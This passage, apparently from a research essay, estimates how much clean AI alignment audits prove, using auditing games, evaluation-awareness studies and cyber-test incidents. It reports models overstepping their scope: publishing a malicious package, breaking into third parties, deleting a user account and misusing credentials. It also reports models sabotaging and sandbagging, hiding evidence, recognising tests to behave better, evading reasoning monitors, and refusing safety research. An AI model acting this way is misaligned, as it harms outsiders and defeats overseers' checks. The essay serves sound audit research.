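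In the January game, too, the evidence was in the scores of individual transcripts but not in the final report. Detection power is therefore a property of the whole procedure, including whoever draws the conclusion. Even if a developer reports that a tool surfaces signs of planted faults 90% of the time, an audit using it could still miss most of the faults.

AuditBench can't supply a likelihood ratio, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. Even if it included sound models, false alarms would be hard to define, because the rules require an investigator to submit ten guesses about each model. The success rates are most useful for comparing tools and training methods, which was the benchmark's purpose.

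### Games in which auditors flagged sound models

Auditors did much worse in the UK AI Security Institute's game than in Anthropic's. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors two models that deliberately underperformed on tests and three that didn't. The researchers included the benign models, which Anthropic's 2025 game had lacked, to penalise auditors who flagged sandbagging too readily. In the first phase, the auditors caught one of the two underperformers and flagged all three benign models. In the second, with stronger methods, they again caught one underperformer and flagged two of the benign models.

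The only model to pass the first phase was thus an underperformer. With equal priors on every rate, a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 in the first phase and 1.25 in the second, so passing would count against a model in both, strongly in the first and slightly in the second. It would be rash to conclude that such audits do harm, because Taylor and colleagues warn that their numbers are too small to estimate detection rates, and the team that built the models was allowed to make the benign ones look suspicious. But the game does show that a suspicious auditor is not automatically a safe one.

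*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports far more audits. Its auditors examined records of research projects rather than models, so the study mainly shows how well people can judge a long transcript. At a 50% confidence threshold, they flagged sabotage in 30 of 55 audits of sabotaged work and 17 of 49 audits of honest work. The likelihood ratio of sabotaged to honest work for an unflagged audit is therefore (25/55)/(32/49), or about 0.70.

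Changing the threshold hardly helps, because a lower one catches more sabotage but also flags many more honest audits. At a 30% confidence threshold, the auditors flagged 82% of the sabotaged audits and 73% of the honest ones, so the likelihood ratio for an unflagged audit was 0.67. At 54%, they flagged 51% and 31%, and the ratio was 0.71. If 1% of projects were sabotaged, an unflagged audit at the 54% threshold would lower that probability to 0.7%, and a flag would raise it to 1.6%. These estimates are less certain than 104 audits might suggest, because the auditors judged only 22 transcripts. Shenoy and colleagues also found that the auditors' ability to tell sabotaged from honest audits was not significantly better than chance.

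Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April with Claude Mythos Preview, also reports results from the company's other exercises. In one, an automated audit identified seven of ten planted quirks without human help. In another, a quick manual review found highly concerning behaviour in four models that had become misaligned through a realistic version of Anthropic's training. The review also found concerning behaviour, though less of it, in all four baseline models. Anthropic attributes this behaviour to how it trained them.

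The likelihood ratio from those eight models depends on what counts as an alarm. If any concerning behaviour counts, the auditors flagged all eight models, and the estimated ratio is 1. If only a finding serious enough to start a major investigation counts, and we assume that none of the baseline models produced one, the estimated ratio is 0.2. The milder findings in the baseline models may not have been false alarms, because a model with no planted fault may still have other faults.

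Anthropic reports that its audits succeeded in every exercise until the latest, in which the audit missed a model that misbehaved only under conditions the audit didn't create. Counting by exercise somewhat overstates how well the audits did, because an exercise in which the audit found seven of ten planted quirks counts as a success. Anthropic says that one of the three missed quirks, a passive kind of underperformance on research, is relevant to the risks it worries about.

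The next table lists the games that had controls. Both rates use the same formula as before, and the last column assumes a prior of 10%.

| Game | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Ratio of a clean result | Probability of the fault after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four retrained models, serious findings only | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 (assumed) | 0.20 | 2.2% |
| Treutlein and colleagues, person and agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.27 | 2.9% |
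| Shenoy and colleagues, 50% threshold | 30 of 55 | 17 of 49 | 0.70 | 7.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 1.25 | 12% |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2.5 | 22% |

We shouldn't average these rows, because the faults, methods and auditors all differed. In the two cases with low ratios, nobody had trained the models to evade the audit they faced, and the auditors had a good idea of what to look for. None of the games supports a ratio near 0.05, the figure Redwood Research wanted for scheming.

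### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

These experiments measure detection power on planted faults, but developers want to know about faults that arise by accident in training. There are good reasons to expect planted faults to be easier to find than accidental ones, and a few to expect them to be harder.

A planted fault usually comes from a short burst of training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of the model's internal representations, which may make the fault easier to audit than one that emerged more diffusely. The training data can also contain evidence of the fault. In the 2025 game, the best team found the crucial documents by searching the model's internal features for ideas related to misbehaving AI. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for the same ideas worked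 just as well. That was possible only because the researchers had written documents explaining the fault, and Anthropic cautions that a natural fault may have no such documents.

Many model organisms also talk about their faults. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases in clinical decisions, and an auditing agent that tried to identify each bias. Through conversation alone, the agent tended to succeed more often with models that stated their bias more often (correlation 0.79). An audit's success against such models partly reflects their candour, and we can't assume that a naturally misaligned model would be as candid. Treutlein and colleagues similarly worried that the statements of intent their agent extracted from the saboteurs might have been a by-product of the training method. They don't think the result depended on those statements, because Bowman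 also found overt acts of sabotage by all three models.

The January saboteurs had two other weaknesses that a real saboteur might lack. They sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice, and nobody had trained them to behave well when they recognised a test.

However, planted misbehaviour may be harder to detect than natural misalignment, because people who build model organisms can design them to defeat auditors, while misalignment that arises by accident in training has no such design. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about whether to do it. A model that had to work out this strategy itself might reveal it in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditors' efforts. Natural misalignment could also be broader. Anthropic argues that an audit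 is more likely to find misalignment that appears in more situations, and the model its audit missed was narrowly misaligned.

The January game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because its controls were more erratic than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say that if the controls had behaved as well as the released models, the scores alone would have been enough to identify every saboteur. But a capable saboteur might also behave that well apart from its sabotage, a case they left to future work.

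The games seem likely to overstate how often an audit would detect the most concerning misalignment, that of a capable model that conceals its aims, because such a model wouldn't volunteer its intentions or sabotage work at random. For cruder faults, the games could overstate or understate detection, and their results may be a fair guide.

A clean result is considerably weaker evidence if detection rates for planted misbehaviour might not transfer to the misalignment we fear. The January estimates of 80% power and 25% false alarms imply a miss rate of 20%. If there is an even chance that the audit flags the feared kind of misalignment no more often than it flags sound models, the average miss rate is 47.5%, the mean of 20% and 75%. The likelihood ratio for a clean result then rises from 0.27 to 0.63, and a clean result lowers a 10% probability of misalignment to 6.6% instead of 2.9%.

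### How to calibrate an audit

Most proposals for improving these experiments call for testing audits on known misbehaviour across the full range of cases they are meant to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues want developers to try their tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future misaligned one. Treutlein and colleagues propose three kinds of saboteur that would be harder to catch: those whose acts look like honest mistakes, those trained to hide their aims, and those that notice when someone is testing them.

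Developers could also vary the strength of a fault, say from flattering users in 5% of conversations to flattering them in 50%, and record how often the audit catches it at each level. This would show how the detection rate changes with the strength of the fault. A clean report could then state the weakest fault of each kind that the audit would probably have caught.

Control models need as much care as faulty ones. They should have had a similar amount of extra training, or auditors may learn to spot retraining instead of misbehaviour. They should also be about as erratic as the models the developer audits in practice, since the false-alarm rate depends heavily on how much odd behaviour auditors have to explain away. Experimenters should fix the threshold for an alarm in advance, because in the exercise with four baseline models, the audit gave good evidence under one threshold and none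 under another.

Auditors' expectations can also affect how often they detect planted misbehaviour. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors that half the transcripts were sabotaged, and acknowledge that a different prior could have changed how the auditors behaved. Bowman knew he was playing a game. A developer could get more realistic detection rates by occasionally including a model with planted misbehaviour in its routine audits without telling the auditors, much as airport managers send dummy weapons through the scanners. It would have to do this for years, or with many models at once, to run enough tests for a precise estimate.

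Automation makes it easier to run many audits, but it doesn't make them independent. AuditBench's 16 runs on each model give a precise figure for that model, but the benchmark covers only 14 behaviours, all planted by the same group of researchers. Calibration also goes out of date, because a more capable model with the same fault might conceal it better. The organisms in these games came from models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer that wants to rely on a measured detection power would have to plant faults in each new generation of models and measure again.

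## Experiments on whether models recognise the test

An audit loses detection power to evaluation awareness only if a misaligned model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Nobody trained the January saboteurs to behave well when they recognised a test, so that game couldn't measure how much power an audit loses this way.

### When recognition raises the miss rate

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 5% of the transcripts it does not recognise as tests and in none of those it does, and the judge spots every instance. If the model never recognises a test, an audit of 100 transcripts will catch it 99.4% of the time. If it has a 29% chance of recognising each transcript as a test, whatever the transcript contains, its rate of misbehaviour falls to 3.55%, and the audit will still catch it 97.3% of the time.

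But if the model recognises every transcript that would tempt it to misbehave, the audit will never catch it. This can happen without a high average rate of recognition. Suppose only ten of the 100 transcripts tempt the model, and it would misbehave in half of those, so its average misbehaviour rate across all 100 is again 5%. If it recognises those ten and 19 of the others, its awareness rate is 29% and the audit's detection power is zero.

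Let p be the model's rate of misbehaviour when it suspects nothing, a the share of tempting transcripts it recognises, and r the share of its misbehaviour that recognition prevents. Then:

rate of misbehaviour in the audit = p × (1 − a × r)

The table applies this to 100 transcripts with p = 5%. The last column assumes a prior of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| What the model recognises | Detection power | Probability of misalignment after a clean result |
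|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.07% |
| A random 29% of transcripts | 97.3% | 0.3% |
| A random 90% of transcripts | 39% | 6.6% |
| Every temptation, but it still misbehaves half as often | 92% | 0.9% |
| Every temptation, and it always behaves well | 0% | 10.5% |

If a model recognises tests at random, auditors can compensate by running more transcripts. An audit of 2,100 transcripts would have a more than 99.99% chance of catching a model that recognised a random 90% of them as tests. Extra transcripts don't help against a model that recognises every temptation as a test, because it would recognise the extra ones too.

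To calculate the miss rate, we need to know how often a misaligned model recognises the tempting transcripts as tests and how much recognising them changes its behaviour. Most published figures are instead average recognition rates over all transcripts, for a model that may not be misaligned.

### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk from the evaluation group Apollo Research, reported awareness rates of 1–2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

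OpenAI tracks a broader habit it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model can do this without concluding that it is being tested. In o3 and newer models, metagaming increased during training meant to improve their abilities. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether a transcript comes from a test. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, a 2025 experiment asked nine models this about 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. The experiment measures what a model can work out when asked, which may be more than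 it would notice unprompted. All the models also labelled too many transcripts as tests, and a model that mistakes real work for a test may restrain itself during real work too.

Neither method detects a suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic uses interpretability tools for that. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gave itself permission to edit a file and then removed the evidence, commenting that this was innocent tidying. One of these tools described the removal as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

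Anthropic used the same kind of evidence to look for evaluation awareness. According to Transformer, the system card for Mythos Preview found that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without writing anything about it. An auditor who relied on the written reasoning would have missed all of these suspicions.

The 29% figure depends on the tool's accuracy. If the tool catches 40% of real suspicions and never reports a false one, the true rate is about 73%. If it catches all of them but also reports a suspicion in 20% of the transcripts where there was none, the true rate is about 11%. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, in the newspaper Business Standard, describes a risk report in which Anthropic concedes that its measures are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers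 believe.

Even an exact figure of 29% would be an average. We couldn't tell from it whether the model recognised a random 29% of transcripts, which would hardly matter, or the 29% that contained the temptations. We also couldn't tell whether the suspicion changed what the model did. The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is slightly more informative about that, since it required a link to a concrete choice, but that choice need not have been between good and bad behaviour.

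### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to alter the model's awareness that it is being tested. Hobbhahn reports that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. So r was above zero in those experiments, and a clean result from models that recognised the test would have been too reassuring.

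Some researchers look for a pattern of activity inside the model that is stronger in tests than in ordinary conversation, suppress it, and run the same scenarios again. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing one such pattern reportedly cut stated awareness of being tested from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. These figures come from Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site and so a weak source.

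If those figures are right, the effect on an audit could be large. A model that misbehaves in 1% of transcripts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100, and one that misbehaves in 9% is almost certain to. With awareness intact, the same 100 transcripts might all have been clean. But suppressing a pattern can also disrupt a model in ways that have nothing to do with tests. To rule this out, researchers need to suppress an unrelated pattern to the same degree and check that misbehaviour doesn't rise as much.

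### What OpenAI found in its Astra models

OpenAI's evidence on its late-2026 models comes mainly from written reasoning. The OpenAI card of 17 November 2026 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, is better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. If the model can keep more out of what it writes, a count of its stated suspicions becomes less trustworthy. thezvi, who quotes both findings, adds that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, "including silently", and expects future Astra models to be aware all the time unless OpenAI changes course. We can't tell from the comparison how many tempting scenarios either model recognised.

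thezvi also suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on biology tests because it sensed an evaluation. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline, while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. This is weak evidence of holding back, since tests with different questions can disagree for many other reasons.

OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking problems, in which a model proves success by finding a hidden string called a flag, and planted a second flag in the software that ran the test. Astra never tried to take the planted flag, although another OpenAI model, Sol, usually did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a LessWrong post, objects that the setup was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half the runs.

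That objection is weaker than it sounds if Astra suspected nothing in the other half of the runs. Suppose Astra would take the flag in 60% of runs in which it suspected nothing and in none of the others. If it had a 50% chance of suspecting a test in each of 20 runs, its chance of never taking the flag would be only 0.08%. If the chance of suspicion were 95%, including suspicions it didn't write down, that figure would be 54%. Whether the clean result means much therefore depends on how often Astra suspected a test without writing it down, which we can't learn by counting written suspicions.

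### Making tests harder to recognise

Auditors can also try to reduce the cues that a model could use to recognise a test. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic distinguishes cues in the environment, such as inconsistent replies from a tool, from cues in the task, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information. Auditors can fix inconsistent replies, but the task is harder to change because an audit has to give the model some chance to misbehave, and the model may recognise the test from that chance.

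Anthropic tested two ways of reducing evaluation awareness on ten models. One was the classifier that sends implausible moves back for rewriting, and the other was using scenarios that people had revised by hand. The revisions included making names and locations more specific and removing language that suggested nobody was watching. On Claude models, the revised scenarios alone cut evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 47.3% drop would take a model from 29% to about 15%.

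How much detection power the remedies recover depends on which transcripts the model stops recognising as tests. In the example with 100 transcripts, if the model recognised a random 29% of them, reducing that share to 15% would raise the power only from 97.3% to 98.7%. If the model instead recognised every temptation, and the remedies stopped it from recognising a random 47.3% of them, the power would rise from zero to 91%.

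Anthropic tuned these remedies only to reduce stated awareness of being tested. It expected them to reduce unstated awareness too, but had no concrete evidence of how much. A model could also mention tests less often while still recognising them just as often, and the measured rate of stated awareness would fall all the same.

For most of the models, rates of misaligned behaviour stayed broadly similar after the changes, even though awareness fell by nearly half. If awareness had been suppressing a lot of misbehaviour, we would expect those rates to have risen. The result is therefore mild evidence that awareness wasn't making these models look much better than they were. It is only mild because the more realistic scenarios also made opportunities to misbehave easier to miss, which could have offset an increase.

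The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) went further by simulating work inside a leading AI company. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe simulations in which a model works there as a research assistant and has chances to sabotage safety research. They built the simulations on Petri and made them resemble the company's internal use of a coding agent. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often than in Petri itself.

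To separate the two sorts of cue, the researchers took real tasks that the institute's staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ran anonymous summaries of them through the simulation. They then showed models the real and simulated records, asking them either to pick the more test-like of two or to judge a single one. The models couldn't reliably tell real work from the same sort of work in the simulation, so the environment no longer provided many clues. But when asked, they could still reliably tell the alignment tests from ordinary real work.

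This suggests that the remaining recognition is concentrated in the tempting transcripts, where it reduces detection power most, so a low average recognition rate could be falsely reassuring. However, the experiment compared harmless real work with simulated work that offered a chance of sabotage, so the models may have been detecting the chance of sabotage rather than the simulation. A model that took every such chance for a test would also behave well when the chance was real. To behave well only in tests, it would have to distinguish real chances of sabotage from simulated ones, and the experiment didn't measure whether the models could do that.

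UK AISI found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to do certain safety research tasks, citing concerns such as their involvement in their own training. A refusal ends the task before the model has much chance to sabotage it, so those runs add little to the clean result. UK AISI also warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that the testing method might not catch this.

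A realistic test should also predict what happens in real use, and auditors can check that without measuring whether the model recognises the test. When Williams and colleagues continued real conversations, the results predicted behaviour in real use much better than results from selected prompts did, although the comparison covered only 13 kinds of misbehaviour.

### When models behave worse in tests

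In December 2026, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. For this one kind of behaviour, the finding is the opposite of the worry so far, which is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen looked at long tasks in which an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), they compared six models' scores on a test of respect for warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The test, "Respecting Warnings", also appears in OpenAI's system card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

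All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, they wrote that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Infobae reports that attempts succeeded 61.3% of the time when the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, compared with 46.1% overall. When the model thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, the rate was 22.8%. This would make sense if the model mistook the warning itself for such an instruction and ignored it.

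Those success rates show only a correlation, since cases that invite a wrong guess may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore told models what the test was for. Naming the correct objective and naming an incorrect one shifted success substantially in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the guess affects behaviour. Saying only that the agent was being evaluated made no significant difference. They take this to mean that awareness alone need not change behaviour, but in most cases the models had already written that they were in a test, so telling them so may have added little.

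The study's test cases also matched the real cases only approximately, Infobae notes, and six models is a small sample. Respecting a warning also takes judgement, so a model that is trying to do well can fail by misreading what the test requires. The result doesn't show that a model concealing its misalignment would do worse in tests, because such a model would have a reason to guess correctly and to look good.

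OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to respect warnings more often in production. A developer could therefore use the test to choose between two models, even though it underestimated how often each respects warnings.

The effect on a clean result is harder to predict. Suppose an audit has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, so that a clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 2.3%. If sound models start misreading the test and the false-alarm rate rises to 40%, a clean result lowers the probability only to 3.6%. If misaligned models also misread the test and this raises the power to 95%, a clean result lowers the probability to 0.9%, which is more reassuring than the 2.3% from the original test.

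An experiment at Anthropic produced a more alarming example of a model that behaves worse when it knows about a grader. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them malformed or impossible. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, learned to cheat and hack. On alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary Opus model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers added a prompt that said it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do the things it had refused.

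For Hacker Opus, r is negative, because recognising a graded task increases misbehaviour. Evaluation awareness can therefore bias an audit in either direction, and removing every sign of a grader is not always safer. Misbehaviour in graded tasks can also do real damage outside the test, sometimes after the model decides that a real system is simulated. An auditor could run each scenario twice, once with a visible grader and once without, and report both results. Hacker Opus would have passed an audit that used only the ungraded version, while the graded version alone would have exaggerated the danger to ordinary users.

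## What happened after clean audits

Games with planted faults measure how well an audit detects faults that researchers designed. We can check an audit against accidental faults by looking at what the audited models were later found to have done. One of the most detailed records is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which examines four incidents in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations during tests.

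### Four break-ins during cyber tests

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must hack a fictional target to find a hidden flag. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

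In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, then published the package, which 15 outside machines installed before PyPI removed it. Anthropic believes these machines belonged to security companies inspecting new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the company's live database.

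Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find its flag and came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted an account. An internal research model's target shut down on schedule, and the model broke into a neighbouring system that belonged to someone else. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the exercise, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it went on to attack a third party.

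In July, Anthropic described the three incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and identified two faults. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

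The evidence for biased reasoning comes partly from showing Mythos 5 the same material in a different context. Anthropic gave fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. The researchers also rewound the transcript to just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

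Opus 4.7 acted recklessly, with little confusion about what was real. It recognized that the company existed but treated it as part of the exercise, and almost never questioned this. Adding a notice that access was forbidden cut the share of reruns in which it accessed the real site from about 69% to 23%.

Anthropic's July judgement is an example of how auditors can miss a problem by explaining away a warning sign. The company now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

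### What the earlier audits had found

Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". But the audits had found some problems. Earlier system cards described milder forms of both faults. Claude Fable 5 had talked itself into price-fixing in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had searched running processes for users' credentials. Anthropic also warned in its April risk report that Mythos Preview could "sometimes employ concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success".

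The auditors therefore knew about this kind of misbehaviour, but not how far a model would take it or what would trigger it. The audits had already found evidence that Claude models sometimes overstep to finish a task. They had found no sign that a model would spend hours attacking strangers to finish an exercise, but this was very weak evidence that it wouldn't, because Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope.

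More sessions of the existing audit would hardly have helped, because none of them included such an exercise. If a model attacks outsiders in 80% of runs of the right exercise, there is a 99% chance of seeing at least one attack in three runs.

The mild recklessness reported in the system cards should have raised readers' estimates of the probability of serious recklessness, even though nobody had seen any serious cases. A model that takes small liberties to get around an obstacle is presumably more likely to take large ones than a model that takes none.

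The audits also produced a faint warning about Mythos 5 itself. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model. One was trained partly on impossible tasks, where it was rewarded for accepting failure. The other was trained without those exercises and was also penalized for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Anthropic released it because employees found it much more usable. The company now calls removing the exercises a mistake.

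A later test aimed at biased reasoning found a clearer difference. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on a broader set of alignment exercises averaged about 2.8. Anthropic had originally passed over a different version, so we can't be sure that the targeted test would have changed the decision. But, as with the small medical trials that Altman and Bland criticised, a difference that can't be distinguished from noise may still be real and important.

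### Repeating the incident in simulation

Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise, in which the only solution lies outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package or breaking into a third party's system. Over 150 runs, the rate was 82% for Claude Mythos 5, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

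The two newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but no better than some older ones. Opus 4.6 took severe action in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company in four runs, so a fairly low rate in the simulation is not very reassuring. Replaying the original transcripts also gave mixed results. At the point where Opus 4.7 first found the real company, Mythos 5.1 held back about 82% of the time and Opus 4.7 about 17%. At a similar point in the internal model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back.

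These percentages don't measure the chance of a break-in during real work. The auditing agent actively tries to provoke misbehaviour, so a fixed test would probably give lower rates, and Anthropic doesn't know how often customers' tasks create similar conditions. The runs were also simulations, and in every run with a severe action, the model had written that something about its situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it took the systems to be real but the people to be bots or actors.

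That makes the result hard to interpret. A model that correctly infers that nobody can be hurt may be harmless in real use, in which case its "attack" is a false alarm. But Mythos 5 also wrote that it was in a simulation when it wasn't, and we can't learn from the simulated exercise which of the newer models would make the same mistake on the real internet.

Anthropic also wrote this test after learning what to look for, so the test, like OpenAI's fixed tests, is weak evidence about faults nobody has discovered yet.

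A model can get a clean result on one test and still show the same fault on another. In a second set of simulations, where the task required a model to cross the boundary of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. But in the separate sandbox test that Help Net Security described, Mythos 5.1 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 21% of scenarios.

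A third simulation gave a more informative null result, because it included a model that misbehaved. It was based on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that studies AI risks. In Anthropic's simplified version, none of eight production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks did so in 38% of runs.

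The zeros therefore can't be due to a test that never provokes an attack from any model. A model that attacks in 38% of runs has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing 20 runs without an attack. But a model that attacks in 1% of runs would do so 82% of the time, so zero attacks in 20 runs is mainly evidence that a model is less willing to attack than the one Anthropic had trained to misbehave.

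### Two searches of the transcripts

The four incidents went unnoticed in Anthropic's records until the company searched its old transcripts. They came from exercises of a type that it regularly runs before a release, and the attack by the early Opus 4.6 took place in January 2026. Each search also produced a null result.

Anthropic began the first search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, so Anthropic relied on an AI agent. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August, while gathering material for METR, and found the fourth incident in it.

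In the second, far larger search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

How reassuring this is depends on the search's recall, the share of real incidents it finds. For a search that found all four known incidents, the methods used for the auditing games give a recall estimate of 83%, with a 95% lower bound of only 47%.

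Suppose we thought there was a 50% chance that the records held one more severe incident. Finding nothing more would lower that chance to 14% if recall is 83%, but only to 35% if recall is 47%.

Even 47% could be too high, because the four incidents were not a random sample. The first search had already found three of them, so they were probably easier than average to find. Anthropic knew about all four when it ran the second search, and all four came from exercises built by the same company. Both searches might miss an incident that looked quite different or left no network address in the transcript.

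Recall also falls at each stage. If the initial scan keeps 90% of incidents and Claude recognises 90% of those, the search finds 81%. A test of one of Anthropic's existing AI monitors gives a specific reason to worry about the second stage. On the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The second search did find the Mythos 5 incident, so its reviewer can't have been completely misled in that case, but the same weakness could have hidden other incidents.

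Anthropic could measure recall better by planting mock incidents of many kinds among the transcripts.

The phrase "as severe" in the September result also matters, because the records did hold other, less serious unauthorised acts. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes a later report of these cases. Claude Haiku 4.5, told to carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Mythos 5, asked to work out where a photo had been taken, found access tokens for a government property map and used them to query the map's server directly.

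Other organisations have reported null results too. In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. We can't give this result much weight without knowing how likely the scan was to find such a hack.

METR also agreed to investigate the Claude incidents independently. Anthropic promised METR an initial eight weeks of wide access to transcripts and to employees, who could share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on that risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication. METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research was separate from the hacking investigation, according to *How is Anthropic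 using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. Most of the evidence about the four incidents therefore comes from Anthropic, whose audits missed them.

### An audit that stopped a release

Incidents show only the faults that audits failed to stop. In September 2026, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is broadly the same kind of fault as in the Claude incidents, but OpenAI found it before customers used the model.

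The case is evidence that pre-release tests can detect overstepping, at least when it is common or blatant enough, but we can't estimate from one success how often they do. It is also hard to check whether the finding was right, because the model was shelved and nobody could see how it would have behaved with customers. The same problem arises whenever an audit stops a release.

### What incident counts leave out

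An audit's miss rate depends on how many faulty models the auditors caught as well as how many they missed. If we choose cases because something went wrong after the audit, we will find only misses, so those cases can't establish that audits always miss.

Suppose 20 models pass their audits and three later cause incidents because of faults the audits should have caught. The table shows how much uncertainty this result would leave.

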